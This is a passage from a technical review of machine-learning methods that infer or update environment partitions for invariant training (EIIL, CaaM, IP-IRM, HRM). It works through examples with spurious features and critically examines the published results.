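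Decorr's clearest successes do involve such models. Liao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data that contained a non-linear term. The average weight on the spurious features was 0.68 for ERM, 0.52 for IRM with k-means environments and 0.30 for IRM with Decorr's. On a real task, estimating the number of people in a room from sensor readings, the squared error at test was 0.27 for Decorr, 0.35 for k-means, 0.69 for EIIL and 0.77 for ERM. The worry about noisy labels also has some support. In predicting from financial indicators whether a share price would rise, EIIL was wrong 49% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 45% for ERM and 44% for Decorr.

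The advantage is less clear on images. On Waterbirds, IRM's average error was 22.7% with Decorr's partition and 23.0% with a random one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Ye and colleagues compared Decorr with soft k-means on their species photographs and found nearly equal results with few environments. With many environments, Decorr brought no improvement or did worse, possibly because each environment then contained too few images.

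## What a single fixed partition leaves out

Splitting the data by a reference model's errors exposes the feature that the model relies on. Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds each have only one spurious feature, so one split can be enough. When a dataset has two, the split may expose only one of them.

### Three features and one split

Suppose the labels are balanced and each example has three binary features that are independent given the label. Background A agrees with the label 90% of the time, hue B 80%, and the true feature C 75%. They contribute ±log 9 = ±2.20, ±log 4 = ±1.39 and ±log 3 = ±1.10 to the logit. Any two of these outweigh the third, so the best predictor on the pooled data, which ERM should learn, is a majority vote with 91.5% accuracy.

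Suppose the reference model has learned only A, as a network might if its training is stopped early. Its errors give the "A split" below. A reference model that had learned only B would give the "B split".

| Environment | A agrees with label | B agrees | C agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A split: A right | 100% | 80% | 75% |
| A split: A wrong | 0% | 80% | 75% |
| B split: B right | 90% | 100% | 75% |
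| B split: B wrong | 90% | 0% | 75% |

In the A split, the relationship of B and C to the label is the same in both environments. A predictor that combines them with their usual weights is optimal in each, so its invariance penalty is zero. It also has the lowest possible summed loss, because when the two environments are weighted equally, A is right half the time and doesn't help predict the label. B and C together give a loss of 0.415 per environment, compared with 0.562 for C alone. IRM therefore drops A and keeps B, whatever the value of λ.

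The resulting predictor follows B whenever B and C disagree, because 1.39 is greater than 1.10. Its accuracy therefore equals B's, which is 80% in training but 10% if B's agreement with the label drops to 10% at test. Using C alone would still give 75%.

The B split shows that B is not invariant. If it replaces the A split, however, A's agreement is 90% in both environments, so the model uses A again and gives it more weight than C. If we keep both splits and require invariance across all four environments, only C meets the requirement. The penalty is essential because minimising the summed loss alone would still favour A and B.

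| Splits used | Features kept | Training accuracy | A drops to 10% | B drops to 10% | Both drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | A, B, C | 91.5% | 63.5% | 70.5% | 14.5% |
| A split | B, C | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B split | A, C | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both | C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With the A split alone, invariant training scores 10% when B reverses, while ERM scores 70.5%. ERM still uses A, which together with C can outweigh a misleading B.

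Training the reference model for longer doesn't solve this. If it learns the full majority vote, C agrees with the label in 80% of the examples the model gets right and 18% of those it gets wrong. This difference is bigger than for A (93% and 53%) or B (85% and 24%), so the split counts against C, the true feature, more than against A or B.

A single fixed partition could work if we knew about both spurious features, A and B. We could make four environments based on whether each feature agrees with the label, and C would be 75% reliable in all of them. But the smallest environment would hold only 2% of the data, and the number of environments doubles with each additional binary feature. With ten features, a single partition covering every combination would need 1,024 environments, while ten separate splits would need only 20 in total.

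### Evidence that this happens

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) proved the general version of this result in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* They take two binary spurious features of unequal strength and one invariant feature, all independent given the label, and split the data by whether the stronger spurious feature agrees with the label. The best classifier under an invariance objective then still depends on the weaker spurious feature. To prevent this, a partition must meet their "falsity exposure" criterion, which requires that any function of the spurious features with the same relation to the label in every environment carry no information about the label. The split on the stronger feature fails this criterion because the weaker feature has the same relation to the label in both environments and is informative about it.

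*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why dealing with one spurious feature can make a model worse on some groups. Alavi edits images, for example by replacing the background, instead of partitioning them, but the theory uses the same kind of data as the worked example. The model classifies a group correctly if the total logit contribution of the features that point to the correct label is larger than that of the features that mislead. Features that the edits have made uninformative add nothing to either total.

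When only B misleads, removing A lowers the total from 1.10 + 2.20 − 1.39 = 1.91 to 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29, and the model then gets all of these examples wrong. In this theory, accuracy can never fall on the group where the model does worst. In the example, that group consists of the cases where both A and B mislead, and accuracy there is zero before and after A is removed. It isn't always necessary to remove every spurious feature. If B agreed with the label only 70% of the time, its contribution would be 0.85, less than C's, and removing A would be enough.

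Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Edits that made the background uninformative lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when the edits covered both features.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence for inferred partitions. It introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has a background and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, each of these two cues matches the car's label 95% of the time, and the cues are independent given the label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from data distributed like the training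 set to images where one or both cues are misleading.

| Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| EIIL, reference trained for 1 epoch | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, reference trained for 2 epochs | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| GroupDRO, true background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, true object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
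| GroupDRO, both sets of labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Training the reference model for one extra epoch changed which cue EIIL reduced dependence on. After the first epoch, an ERM model's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After the second, both figures were a little above 70%. EIIL therefore reduced dependence on the background and increased dependence on the object with the one-epoch reference model, and did the reverse with the two-epoch model.

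The GroupDRO results show that the problem persists even without inference errors. When GroupDRO had perfect labels for the background alone, its drop on images with a misleading object was more than twice ERM's. EIIL improved on ERM where both cues mislead, so a partition that misses a confounder can still help in the worst case, but EIIL was still much worse there than GroupDRO with labels for both cues.

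### Partitioning as causal adjustment

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, use a causal argument to reach a similar conclusion. They treat the context S of a photograph as a confounder, a common cause of the image X and the label Y that is not what the label describes. For example, the ground is a confounder if most birds in the training set stand on it.

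Causal inference has a standard remedy, called backdoor adjustment. We predict the label separately within each value of the confounder and then average the predictions, using weights that do not depend on the image. Wang and colleagues let the splits t of a partition play the part of the confounder's values:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σₜ P(Y | X, t) · P(t).

The expression do(X) means that we set X by intervention, which breaks its usual connection with the context. With m splits, P(t) is set to 1/m.

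The sum should run over every value of the confounder. For photographs, the confounder would include background, lighting, viewpoint and anything else that affects both the picture's content and its label. Wang and colleagues argue that one small set of splits is far from enough, and their method adds new partitions during training. In the three-feature example, A and B together have four possible values, and the A split gives no information about B.

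### When a split also removes something useful

A coarse split can cause the opposite problem if it separates the data by a useful feature as well as by context. Wang and colleagues use the term "mediator" for such a feature, which lies on the useful path from image to label. A bird's wing is one example. If one split contains the sky photographs, nearly all its birds have open wings, while most birds in the other splits have folded wings. The wing's relation to the label then varies between splits, so an invariant learner discards it along with the sky.

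Suppose half the images in each split show birds. In the sky split, 90% of the birds have open wings, and 10% of the other images contain something that looks like open wings. An image that appears to show open wings is then of a bird with probability 0.9. In the ground split, the figures are 20% and 10%, so the probability is 0.67. Open wings are evidence for "bird" in both splits, but they violate the invariance condition because the strength of the evidence differs.

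Wang and colleagues express this over-adjustment by adding the mediator M to the formula. If M and S are independent given the image, the adjustment becomes

P(Y | do(X)) = Σₛ Σₘ P(Y | X, s, m) · P(m | X) · P(s).

If the splits mix the confounder and the mediator, P(m | X, s) replaces P(m | X), and Wang and colleagues say this makes the estimate wrong. The change of formula alone does not prove that, because by the law of total probability the new version is the original adjustment written out in full, and it is correct whenever s is a true confounder. The estimate goes wrong when the splits also hold the mediator fixed, because comparing images within such a split blocks the path through the wing. The evidence that this happens in trained networks is mostly visual. In Wang and colleagues' example photographs, the attention map of a model trained on context splits misses the birds' open wings.

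### Why not use every context as its own environment?

A finer split would separate sky from ground, but some classes never occur in some contexts. Photographs of fish in the sky, for example, are hard to find. Adjustment requires every class to be possible in every context, which is called positivity. Invariant training has a similar problem, because an environment that contains only elephants is as useless to IRM as the single-label Waterbirds groups.

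Wang and colleagues tested different numbers of splits on NICO, a collection of photographs labelled by object and context. They used ten kinds of animal, with seven contexts per animal in training and three more that appeared only at test. Many contexts appeared with only one animal. For example, only elephants appeared "in circus" and only rats "in hole". The training set was also uneven, since the rarest context for each animal kept only 2% of its images. To make a given number of splits, they sorted the images by context and cut the list into equal parts.

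The accuracy of methods trained on these splits stayed fairly stable with two to four splits, then dropped sharply when every context became its own environment. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing classes. This is plausible, but the finest environments were also very small, and the test doesn't separate the two causes. Accuracy also changed little between two splits and four, which gives little support to their claim that a few splits cover too little.

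Using human context labels did not help much either. With splits made from these labels, IRM reached 41.5% accuracy on the test images and REx 41.2%, compared with 42.6% for an ordinary ResNet-18, a small image network. Without the labels, IRM reached 41.2%. A method that trains a separate classifier on each split and penalises differences between their weights did slightly better than the ordinary network, at 43.0%. These results are consistent with the causal argument, but we can't tell from them whether missed confounders, discarded mediators or optimisation difficulties were responsible.

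### Is IRM's penalty a form of adjustment?

Wang and colleagues describe partitioning as equivalent to backdoor adjustment and use an IRM-style penalty to carry out the adjustment. In their appendix, they derive the adjustment formula from the standard rules of causal inference, but they do not derive the penalty this way. They argue only that summing the splits' losses would amount to ordinary training, so a further term must pick out what the splits have in common.

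We can compare the two procedures on coloured MNIST, with colour agreeing with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Suppose we split the images into red and green. A classifier trained on images of only one colour cannot use colour to predict the label. If the shape indicates label 1, the red classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.944 and the green classifier gives it 0.346, an average of 0.645. If the shape indicates label 0, the average is 0.355. The adjusted prediction therefore follows shape. But IRM keeps colour, which has zero penalty under this split, as with the red and green clusters described earlier.

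When the images are split by whether colour agrees with the label, IRM drops colour and keeps shape. Adjustment fails completely, because colour determines the label within each split. For every image, red or green, the classifier from one split gives label 1 a probability of 1 and the classifier from the other gives it 0, so the average is always 0.5.

| Partition of coloured MNIST | Adjustment | IRM |
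|---|---|---|
| Red / green | Follows shape, 75% at test | Follows colour, 10% at test |
| Colour agrees / disagrees | 0.5 for every image | Follows shape, 75% at test |

Adjustment and IRM are therefore not equivalent, and they need opposite kinds of partition. Adjustment needs the confounder to be constant within each split, while IRM needs the confounder's relation to the label to change between splits. *Finding Valid Adjustments under Non-ignorability with Minimal DAG Knowledge* (2021) uses the two in sequence, first applying IRM to artificial subsamples to search for variables to adjust for.

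The three-feature and wing examples follow directly from the invariance condition, so missed confounders and over-adjustment are still problems for IRM. But the adjustment formula does not reliably identify the partition IRM needs.

Even with a suitable partition, IRM matches causal invariance only for some kinds of data. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) defines the goal as a representation that would stay the same if only the spurious factors changed. When the useful features cause the label, such a representation satisfies IRM's condition. But a representation can also satisfy the condition without being causally invariant, as in the three-feature example, where the predictor keeps B.

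When the label causes the features, as in coloured MNIST, even the right representation can violate IRM's condition. Given the label, the representation has the same distribution in every environment, but one label may be more common in some environments than in others. If shape is 75% reliable, a shape that points to 1 is right with probability 0.75 when half the labels are 1, and 0.92 when 80% are. IRM would reject shape because of this difference, although shape depends on the label in the same way in both cases. Wang and Veitch show that weighting the examples to equalise the label proportions solves the problem, and that IRM fails on a simplified coloured MNIST without this step.

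Inferred partitions can easily produce environments with different label proportions. Chen and colleagues prove that when this happens, a predictor that satisfies the invariance condition must depend on the spurious features. They then ran EIIL's partitioning step on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one environment and 0.17 in the other.

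Their own method, SCILL, also keeps a fixed partition. It groups examples by the reference model's output, so that within a group this output gives no further information about the label, and then reweights the examples to give every group the same label proportions. On coloured MNIST, this would mean separating red digits from green ones and balancing the labels within each colour, so that colour no longer helps predict the label. SCILL did better than EIIL on both image and language tasks. However, its guarantee requires an ideal reference model. In the three-feature example, that model would have to use both A and B and ignore C.

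### When the causal relation itself varies

So far C has had the same relation to the label everywhere. In real data, even a genuine cause may have different effects in different places or periods, and strict invariance then removes it. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, illustrate this with a regression:

y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise, where c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others.

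Both x₁ and x₂ cause y, while x₃ is an effect of y and therefore spurious. The variance σ² of x₁, x₂ and the noise changes between environments. IRM correctly rejects x₃, but it also rejects x₂ because the sign of its coefficient changes with c. This leaves only x₁, and the mean squared error is 2σ². If we apply IRM separately to the environments with c = +1 and those with c = −1, x₂ is invariant within each set and the error falls to σ², while x₃ is still rejected.

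This requires knowing which value of c applies at test. If we choose the wrong model, the error is 5σ², much higher than if we had ignored x₂. Partial invariance gives up some protection against unknown shifts in exchange for better accuracy on a shift we know something about.

Choraria and colleagues used IRM to predict house prices, treating each decade of construction as an environment and testing on houses built from 1970 to 2010. When trained on houses from 1910 to 1970, IRM had an average squared error of 0.522. Leaving out the two oldest decades reduced this to 0.427. But ERM also improved, from 0.475 to 0.431, so more relevant training data probably explains much of IRM's gain. IRM's remaining advantage was in the worst test decade, where its error was 0.873 and ERM's was 0.963.

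The results on other data are less certain. For recognising scientific terms in papers from 2010 to 2016, IRM's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.2% when the penalty covered only the environments with more recent papers and the ordinary loss covered all of them. ERM reached 80.4% at best, and the variation between runs was often about as large as the difference. On photographs of cats and dogs in different settings, average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 73.5%, but there were only three runs and their results varied widely.

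Partial invariance is a reason not to keep adding environments until they expose every spurious feature. Each new environment can also expose harmless variation in a useful feature, and IRM doesn't distinguish this from variation in a spurious one. Choraria and colleagues used dates and image tags to judge which environments were close to the test data. Without such information, the computation needed to find the right set of environments grows exponentially with their number.

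## Adding new partitions during training

A partition that exposes one spurious feature can fail to expose another, as in the three-feature example. One remedy is to train on the first partition, search for another, and train again. Two methods from 2021, by overlapping teams, work this way. The causal attention module (CaaM) classifies labelled images, and IP-IRM learns features from unlabelled ones. They also treat the old partitions differently, and this difference matters more than their descriptions suggest.

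### CaaM's two branches

Wang and colleagues designed CaaM as an add-on to existing image networks. Many such networks use attention, which means that they compute weights between 0 and 1 for their own features, so that some parts of an image count more than others. CaaM uses each weight twice. If x is a feature and z its attention score, the two branches are

c = σ(z) · x and s = σ(−z) · x = (1 − σ(z)) · x,

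where σ is the logistic function. A feature with weight 0.9 sends 90% of its value to c and 10% to s, so the branches always add up to x. The aim is for c to hold the causal features, such as the bird and its wings, and for s to hold the confounder, such as the sky. In the version for vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches, the second branch reverses the sign of the attention scores, so the patches that count least in one branch count most in the other.

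The formula is symmetrical and does not determine which branch gets the bird. That depends on the training, which goes as follows.

1. Train an ordinary model and find the partition on which it is least invariant. By default the partition has four splits.
2. In the minimising step, train both branches together with three classifiers. The first, f, uses c + s and has the ordinary loss on all the data. The second, g, uses only c and has an invariance penalty across the current splits. The third, h, uses only s and has the ordinary loss.
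3. In the maximising step, freeze the network and search for the partition on which h has the largest invariance loss.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new partition. Wang and colleagues used between 5 and 20 rounds.

At test time only c and g are used to make the prediction.

The classifier f is meant to keep the network from discarding context. Context helps f classify the training data, while the penalty on g pushes context out of c, so it should end up in s. No loss directly trains s to hold context. According to the appendix, h trains while the branch that provides its input stays fixed.

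Step 3 is close to EIIL's search, but uses the confounder branch in place of the reference model. It maximises the loss plus the IRMv1 penalty, which dominates because it has a weight of one million. During the search, CaaM draws hard assignments from each example's split probabilities and uses a smooth approximation to get gradients.

Wang and colleagues describe steps 2 and 3 as a minimax game, but the two steps do not push the same quantity in opposite directions. Step 2 concerns c, step 3 concerns s, and their penalties differ. In step 2, each split has its own linear classifier on c, and the penalty is the variance of these classifiers' weights. The average of these classifiers serves as g at test time.

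The appendix also gives an argument for convergence. A better partition gives a cleaner c, which leaves a cleaner s, which in turn gives a better partition. If the partition and the features were ideal, no step would change them, but the argument does not show that training from a biased model reaches this ideal.

The three-feature example shows how the process could get stuck. After training on the A split, c holds B and C while s holds A. The classifier h then relies on A, so the search returns the A split again. B is still in c, where CaaM does not search. In a real network the attention weights are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so some of B would leak into s and a later round might find it, but nothing in the losses requires this.

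### What happens to CaaM's old partitions

Wang and colleagues present the repeated search as a way to enlarge the sum in the backdoor adjustment. After N rounds, they write,

P(Y | do(X)) ≈ Σᵢ Σₜ P(Y | X, t) · P(t),

where i runs over the rounds and t over the splits found in round i. (With P(t) = 1/m as before, the total also has to be divided by N to be a probability.) This reads as though the final model took account of every partition.

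The training procedure never computes this sum. In the appendix's algorithm, each minimising step uses only the current partition, and the next maximising step overwrites it. Wang and colleagues say that a previous partition "will still play its role partially" because the task and its labels stay the same. This influence could persist only through the network's weights, which pass from one round to the next.

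That is a much weaker form of memory than a stored penalty. In the three-feature example, the model uses A again once the B split replaces the A split. In CaaM, whether a suppressed feature comes back this way depends on how long each round lasts and how far the weights move.

### CaaM's results

Wang and colleagues tested CaaM on NICO, the animal photographs with unusual contexts, and on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because standard classifiers misclassify them. For the ImageNet-A test, they trained on ImageNet-9, a set of about 54,600 images in nine broad classes. The table gives test accuracy for the networks based on ResNet18.

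| Method | Partition | NICO | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 42.61% | 33.67% |
| ResNet18 with ordinary attention | None | 42.46% | 34.31% |
| IRM | Fixed | 41.46% | 33.52% |
| CaaM | Fixed | 45.77% | 35.60% |
| CaaM | Updated | 46.62% | 38.55% |
| CaaM, random assignments | New random one each phase | 43.38% | – |
| CaaM, weights restarted each phase | Updated | 44.46% | – |

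The fixed partitions for NICO come from human context labels. Wang and colleagues made those for ImageNet-9 by clustering texture features from another network, although the paper groups both under the same heading.

On NICO, CaaM with updated partitions beats plain ResNet18 by 4.0 points, but a fixed partition already gives 3.2 of these, and updating adds only 0.85. The scores are consistent with a test set of 1,300 images, on which the updated and fixed versions would have 606 and 595 correct answers. At that size, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. The tables give one figure per setting with no standard deviations, so we can't tell whether the eleven-image difference would appear again if training were repeated. Increasing the number of layers with CaaM attention from one to two made a bigger difference, raising accuracy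 with a fixed partition from 44.54% to 45.77%.

The gain from updating is larger on ImageNet-A, at 2.95 points. However, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) state in the notes to the released *CaaM* code that the paper reports the best performance separately for each of the three ImageNet measures, and that they did not save the model with the best ImageNet-A score. This suggests that they selected that model by its score on the shifted test data, which would make the ImageNet-A figure too optimistic. If they chose the fixed-partition model in the same way, the comparison between the two models is more reliable than either score alone.

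Results with a small vision transformer give less support for updating the partitions. On NICO, the model scored 37.54% with the fixed partition and 37.61% with updated ones, a difference of one image. On ImageNet-A, it scored 32.01% and 32.38%. The unmodified transformer scored 35.62% on NICO and 31.28% on ImageNet-A, so CaaM again helped, but it achieved nearly all of its gain on NICO without updating.

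Even a clear difference in results between the two versions of CaaM would not isolate the effect of updating the partition, because one version uses supplied splits while the other infers its own and then re-estimates them. A run that inferred a partition once and kept it would separate the effect of updating from the effect of inferring.

The random-assignment control keeps the two branches and the repeated rounds but replaces the search with random splits. These splits give the invariance penalty no useful signal, and accuracy falls to 43.38%, less than a percentage point above plain ResNet18. The extra attention branch therefore adds little accuracy by itself. The content of the splits matters, and on NICO both the human-made and the inferred splits work much better than random ones.

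Earlier partitions can affect the final model only through the weights, so restarting the weights removes their influence. Restarting lowered the score by 2.2 points, as we would expect if the network had retained something useful from those partitions. But a restart also discards ordinary progress in learning to recognise animals. Telling the two explanations apart would require a control that gave the restarted network enough time to catch up. Wang and colleagues say that restarting lowers scores more than randomising does. That holds for the transformer, which scored 35.46% with restarting and 36.15% with randomising, but on the ResNet18 test set randomising was worse.

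Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the strongly attended area in ImageNet-9 images lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The share was 69.7% for ordinary attention, 77.5% for CaaM with fixed partitions and 78.4% for CaaM with updated partitions. On NICO, CaaM improved accuracy over ordinary attention by 9.6% in frequent contexts and 13.4% in rare or unseen ones. These must be relative improvements, since the overall gain is only 4.2 points. A method that reduces dependence on context should help more in rare contexts, as CaaM does here.

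CaaM still attended to the wrong things in some images, especially when an animal appeared with people or other animals. *Meta-Causal Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) found similar errors on NICO++, a dataset related to NICO. CaaM attended to a cyclist in a picture labelled "bicycle" and a bench in a picture labelled "cat", possibly because the training data was imbalanced. The paper proposes a competing method and selected these examples, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

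The code notes also report that MixUp, which trains a network on blends of pairs of images, raised CaaM's accuracy on NICO to about 50–51%. This gain of roughly four points is several times the measured gain from updating the partition. On plain ResNet18, MixUp slightly lowered test accuracy, to 41.46%.

### IP-IRM: a list of partitions without labels

*Self-Supervised Learning Disentangled Group Representation as Feature* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns features from images without class labels. Its method, iterative partition-based invariant risk minimisation (IP-IRM), keeps every partition it finds and penalises the network on all of them.

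It builds on contrastive learning. The network receives an image and an altered copy, for example one that has been cropped or recoloured, and learns to match the two while telling them apart from other images. Let x be an image's feature vector and x* that of its altered copy. For one subset k of a partition, the loss is

Lₖ(θ) = Σₓ −log [ exp(θ · x·x*) / Σₓ′ exp(θ · x·x′) ],

where the outer sum runs over the images in the subset, and x′ runs over the altered copies and the other images in it. The product x·x′ measures how similar two feature vectors are. The multiplier θ is fixed at 1 and has the same purpose as w in IRMv1.

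IP-IRM's goal also differs from IRM's. Without class labels, IP-IRM cannot identify which features are spurious, so it aims to disentangle the features by giving each factor of variation its own part of the feature vector. Turning a red 7 into a green 7 should then change the part for colour but not the part for digits.

Training starts with a single partition that puts all the images in one subset, which amounts to ordinary contrastive learning. It then alternates between two steps.

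1. Train the network φ on every partition P in the list 𝒫:

   minimise Σ_P Σₖ { Lₖ + λ₁ · [slope of Lₖ with respect to θ, at θ = 1]² } over φ.

2. Freeze φ and find the division into two subsets that maximises the same kind of expression, with weight λ₂. Add it to 𝒫.

The search uses continuous values and then rounds them to hard assignments. In the experiments, it started from random values each time and ran every 30 or 50 epochs, depending on the dataset. A 400-epoch run with a search every 50 epochs therefore adds about seven partitions.

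### What the search in IP-IRM looks for

A red 0, a green 0, a red 1 and a green 1 are enough to show what step 2 rewards. In this example, the network codes colour as +1 or −1 in one coordinate and the digit as +1 or −1 in another, and altered copies have the same features as their originals. The similarity of two images is then 2 if they share both colour and digit, 0 if they share only one and −2 if they share neither.

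If we divide the images by colour, the model must distinguish each image from one with the same colour but a different digit, and the loss per image is log(1 + 2e⁻²) = 0.24. If we pair the red 0 with the green 1, and the green 0 with the red 1, the images in each subset are easier to distinguish and the loss is log(1 + 2e⁻⁴) = 0.04. The slope is also steeper when we divide by colour (−0.43 against −0.14). The search therefore selects subsets whose images have something in common. Dividing by digit works exactly as well as dividing by colour.

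This criterion differs from the one in supervised IRM, where splitting the data into red and green images gives colour zero penalty. When the task is to tell images apart, the same split is informative because colour helps in the full dataset but not within a subset of a single colour.

The features in the example are already disentangled, with one coordinate for each factor, and dividing the data by colour gives both subsets the same loss and the same slope. The penalty is still not zero, because a larger θ would lower the loss on both subsets. A high value in step 2 therefore does not prove that two factors are still mixed, and the search will always return some partition, even if no mixed factors remain.

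### The convergence claim

Wang and colleagues claim that IP-IRM converges to a fully disentangled representation. By their central theorem, the features are disentangled, apart from the factors that the image alterations already cover, if and only if the contrastive loss is invariant across the two subsets for each factor. If some factor is still mixed with others, there is a partition on which the loss is not invariant. Step 2 finds that partition, step 1 separates the factor, and storing the partition keeps the factor separate. Since the number of factors is finite, the process must end.

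For the argument to hold, each factor must be able to change while the others stay the same, so that any image could be turned into any other by changing one factor at a time. Both steps must also find their true optimum, which gradient methods on a deep network do not guarantee. The proof that step 2 isolates a single factor also requires each factor to have two values and the dataset to be large enough to contain the necessary combinations.

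Photographs often break the first assumption. Fish in the sky are as much of a problem here as they were for adjustment. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Disentangled Representation Learning*, that the definition IP-IRM relies on assumes independent factors, and that some causal approaches have dropped this assumption. In one example, the length of a pendulum's shadow depends on both the pendulum's angle and the light's position, so it can't vary while those two stay fixed.

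Adding partitions is also hard in practice. In the notes to the released IP-IRM code, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2021) call the optimisation "tricky" and list as open questions when to search for a new partition, how long to search, and how to tell that a step has converged. The code has an option that keeps the two subsets from becoming too unequal in size. Keeping the earlier partitions is also optional, though the example training command includes that option.

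### IP-IRM's results

On a version of coloured MNIST with only the digits 0 and 1, one partition separated red from green digits and another separated upright from slanted ones, although nobody had labelled slant. On the full dataset, the search also found a partition by digit. That last partition could make a supervised invariant learner discard the digit's shape, but IP-IRM can use it because the method separates features without discarding them.

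On coloured MNIST, IP-IRM averaged 0.906 across several measures of disentanglement, compared with 0.873 for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, IP-IRM averaged 0.672 and SimCLR 0.645. These scores are averages over four runs. The Shapes3D scores exclude the colours of the objects and the room, because the altered copies change colours and the network therefore learns to ignore them. With colour included, IP-IRM scored 0.562, and a method based on generating images scored 0.704.

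For most of the other tests, Wang and colleagues froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them with labels.

| Test | Base method | Base alone | With IP-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, 400 epochs | SimCLR | 78.89% | 84.44% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 epochs | SimCLR | 66.63% | 69.55% |
| ImageNet, 200 epochs | SimCLR | 63.1% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 epochs | MoCo-v2 | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| NICO | MoCo-v2 | 78.0% | 79.5% |
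| NICO | SimSiam | 66.7% | 70.9% |

The gains from IP-IRM vary a lot with the base method. On STL10, a collection of small photographs, IP-IRM added 5.6 points to SimCLR but only 0.2 to a stronger contrastive method that concentrates on hard-to-distinguish images. On CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, IP-IRM reached 73.99% with 1,000 epochs and MixUp, slightly above ordinary supervised training (73.72%) and slightly below supervised training with MixUp (74.19%).

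NICO is the only one of these tests designed around a shift in context. Its scores are not comparable with CaaM's, because the networks here had already been trained on the much larger ImageNet. Wang and colleagues also report the best accuracy reached at any point in training. They found that replacing the usual classifier with one based on distances between features improved results by more than 10%, which is more than IP-IRM added to any of the base methods.

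Disentanglement alone also does not protect a classifier from a shortcut. If the labelled data mostly show dogs on grass, a classifier can still use the part of the feature vector that represents grass. Wang and colleagues expect it to ignore that part because the background varies within some classes and so predicts the label poorly. This works only to the extent that the labelled data contain such variation.

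Disentangled features should be most useful when labels are scarce, and the results fit this. With five labelled examples per class, average accuracy over ten datasets was 69.4% for IP-IRM and 67.2% for MoCo-v2. The gain was about 1.0 point with twenty examples per class, and 0.6 points with full training sets on a slightly different group of datasets.

None of these results shows that the gains come from storing the partitions. The ablation study varies the penalty weights and the length of training. Accuracy was best with λ₁ and λ₂ between 0.2 and 0.5 and dropped sharply at λ₁ = 1, where the penalty starts to interfere with learning to tell images apart. On STL10, IP-IRM kept improving after SimCLR began to level off at about 150 epochs. Later partitions that exposed new factors could explain this, but a single partition kept from early in training might have had the same effect.

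### The cost of keeping partitions

Storing a partition takes almost no memory. A division into two subsets needs one bit per image, or about 160 kilobytes for the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet. Even CaaM's table of probabilities for four splits of ImageNet-9 would take less than a megabyte.

The extra computation comes from training on the partitions. Ordinary contrastive learning can compute each image's features once and reuse them for every partition, so an additional partition only requires some extra arithmetic on the similarities. With MixUp, however, IP-IRM blends images only within a subset, so each partition produces different blends and the network has to process them separately. Training time then grows in proportion to the number of partitions. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the list to about five in these runs and dropped the oldest whenever they added a new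 one.

The following table covers a method that adds a partition in each of 20 rounds and has to process each partition separately. One unit is one round of training on one partition.

| What happens to old partitions | In use in round 20 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced, as in CaaM | 1 | 20 |
| Latest five kept | 5 | 90 |
| All kept | 20 | 210 |

The searches add to this whichever policy the method follows. In each round, CaaM trains the classifier h for up to 100 epochs, then searches for a partition for up to 100 more with the rest of the network frozen. IP-IRM's code can extract all the features first and search on those, which its developers describe as a compromise to save time. CaaM's attention layers also slow the network itself. ResNet18 with two of them needs about 23% more computation per image than with one ordinary attention layer, although it has almost the same number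 of parameters.

Limiting the list to five partitions makes IP-IRM partly like CaaM, because a dropped partition affects the model only through the current weights. This is a disadvantage when a confounder has been missed. In the three-feature example, the model is protected against both A and B only while both splits are in use.

Over-adjustment, by contrast, favours replacing old partitions over keeping them. Suppose the first partition mixes sky with open wings, so training on it suppresses both. CaaM's developers hope that later partitions will spread birds with open wings across all the splits, so that the wing is no longer penalised. That can work if the new partition replaces the old one, but if a supervised method kept both, the first would keep penalising the wing however good the second was.

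## Re-estimating the partition as the model changes

An algorithm can identify a spurious feature only by comparing environments in which that feature's relation to the label varies, but building such environments requires knowing which features are spurious. EIIL avoids this circularity by assuming that a reference model's errors already indicate the spurious feature. Another option is to start with a rough partition, use it to make an initial estimate of which features are invariant, and then use that estimate to improve the partition. CaaM's repeated search works this way, as do several other methods that use different signals to assign examples to environments.

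### Clustering by how features predict the label

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes this circular dependency and bases a method, HRM, on it. HRM is for tabular data and assumes that some columns are invariant and the others spurious. The paper calls the spurious columns variant features, and HRM keeps updating its estimate of which columns these are.

1. Treat every column as variant to begin with.
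2. Sort the examples into K clusters. Each cluster has its own model, which predicts the label from the variant features, and an example tends to join the cluster whose model predicts its label best.
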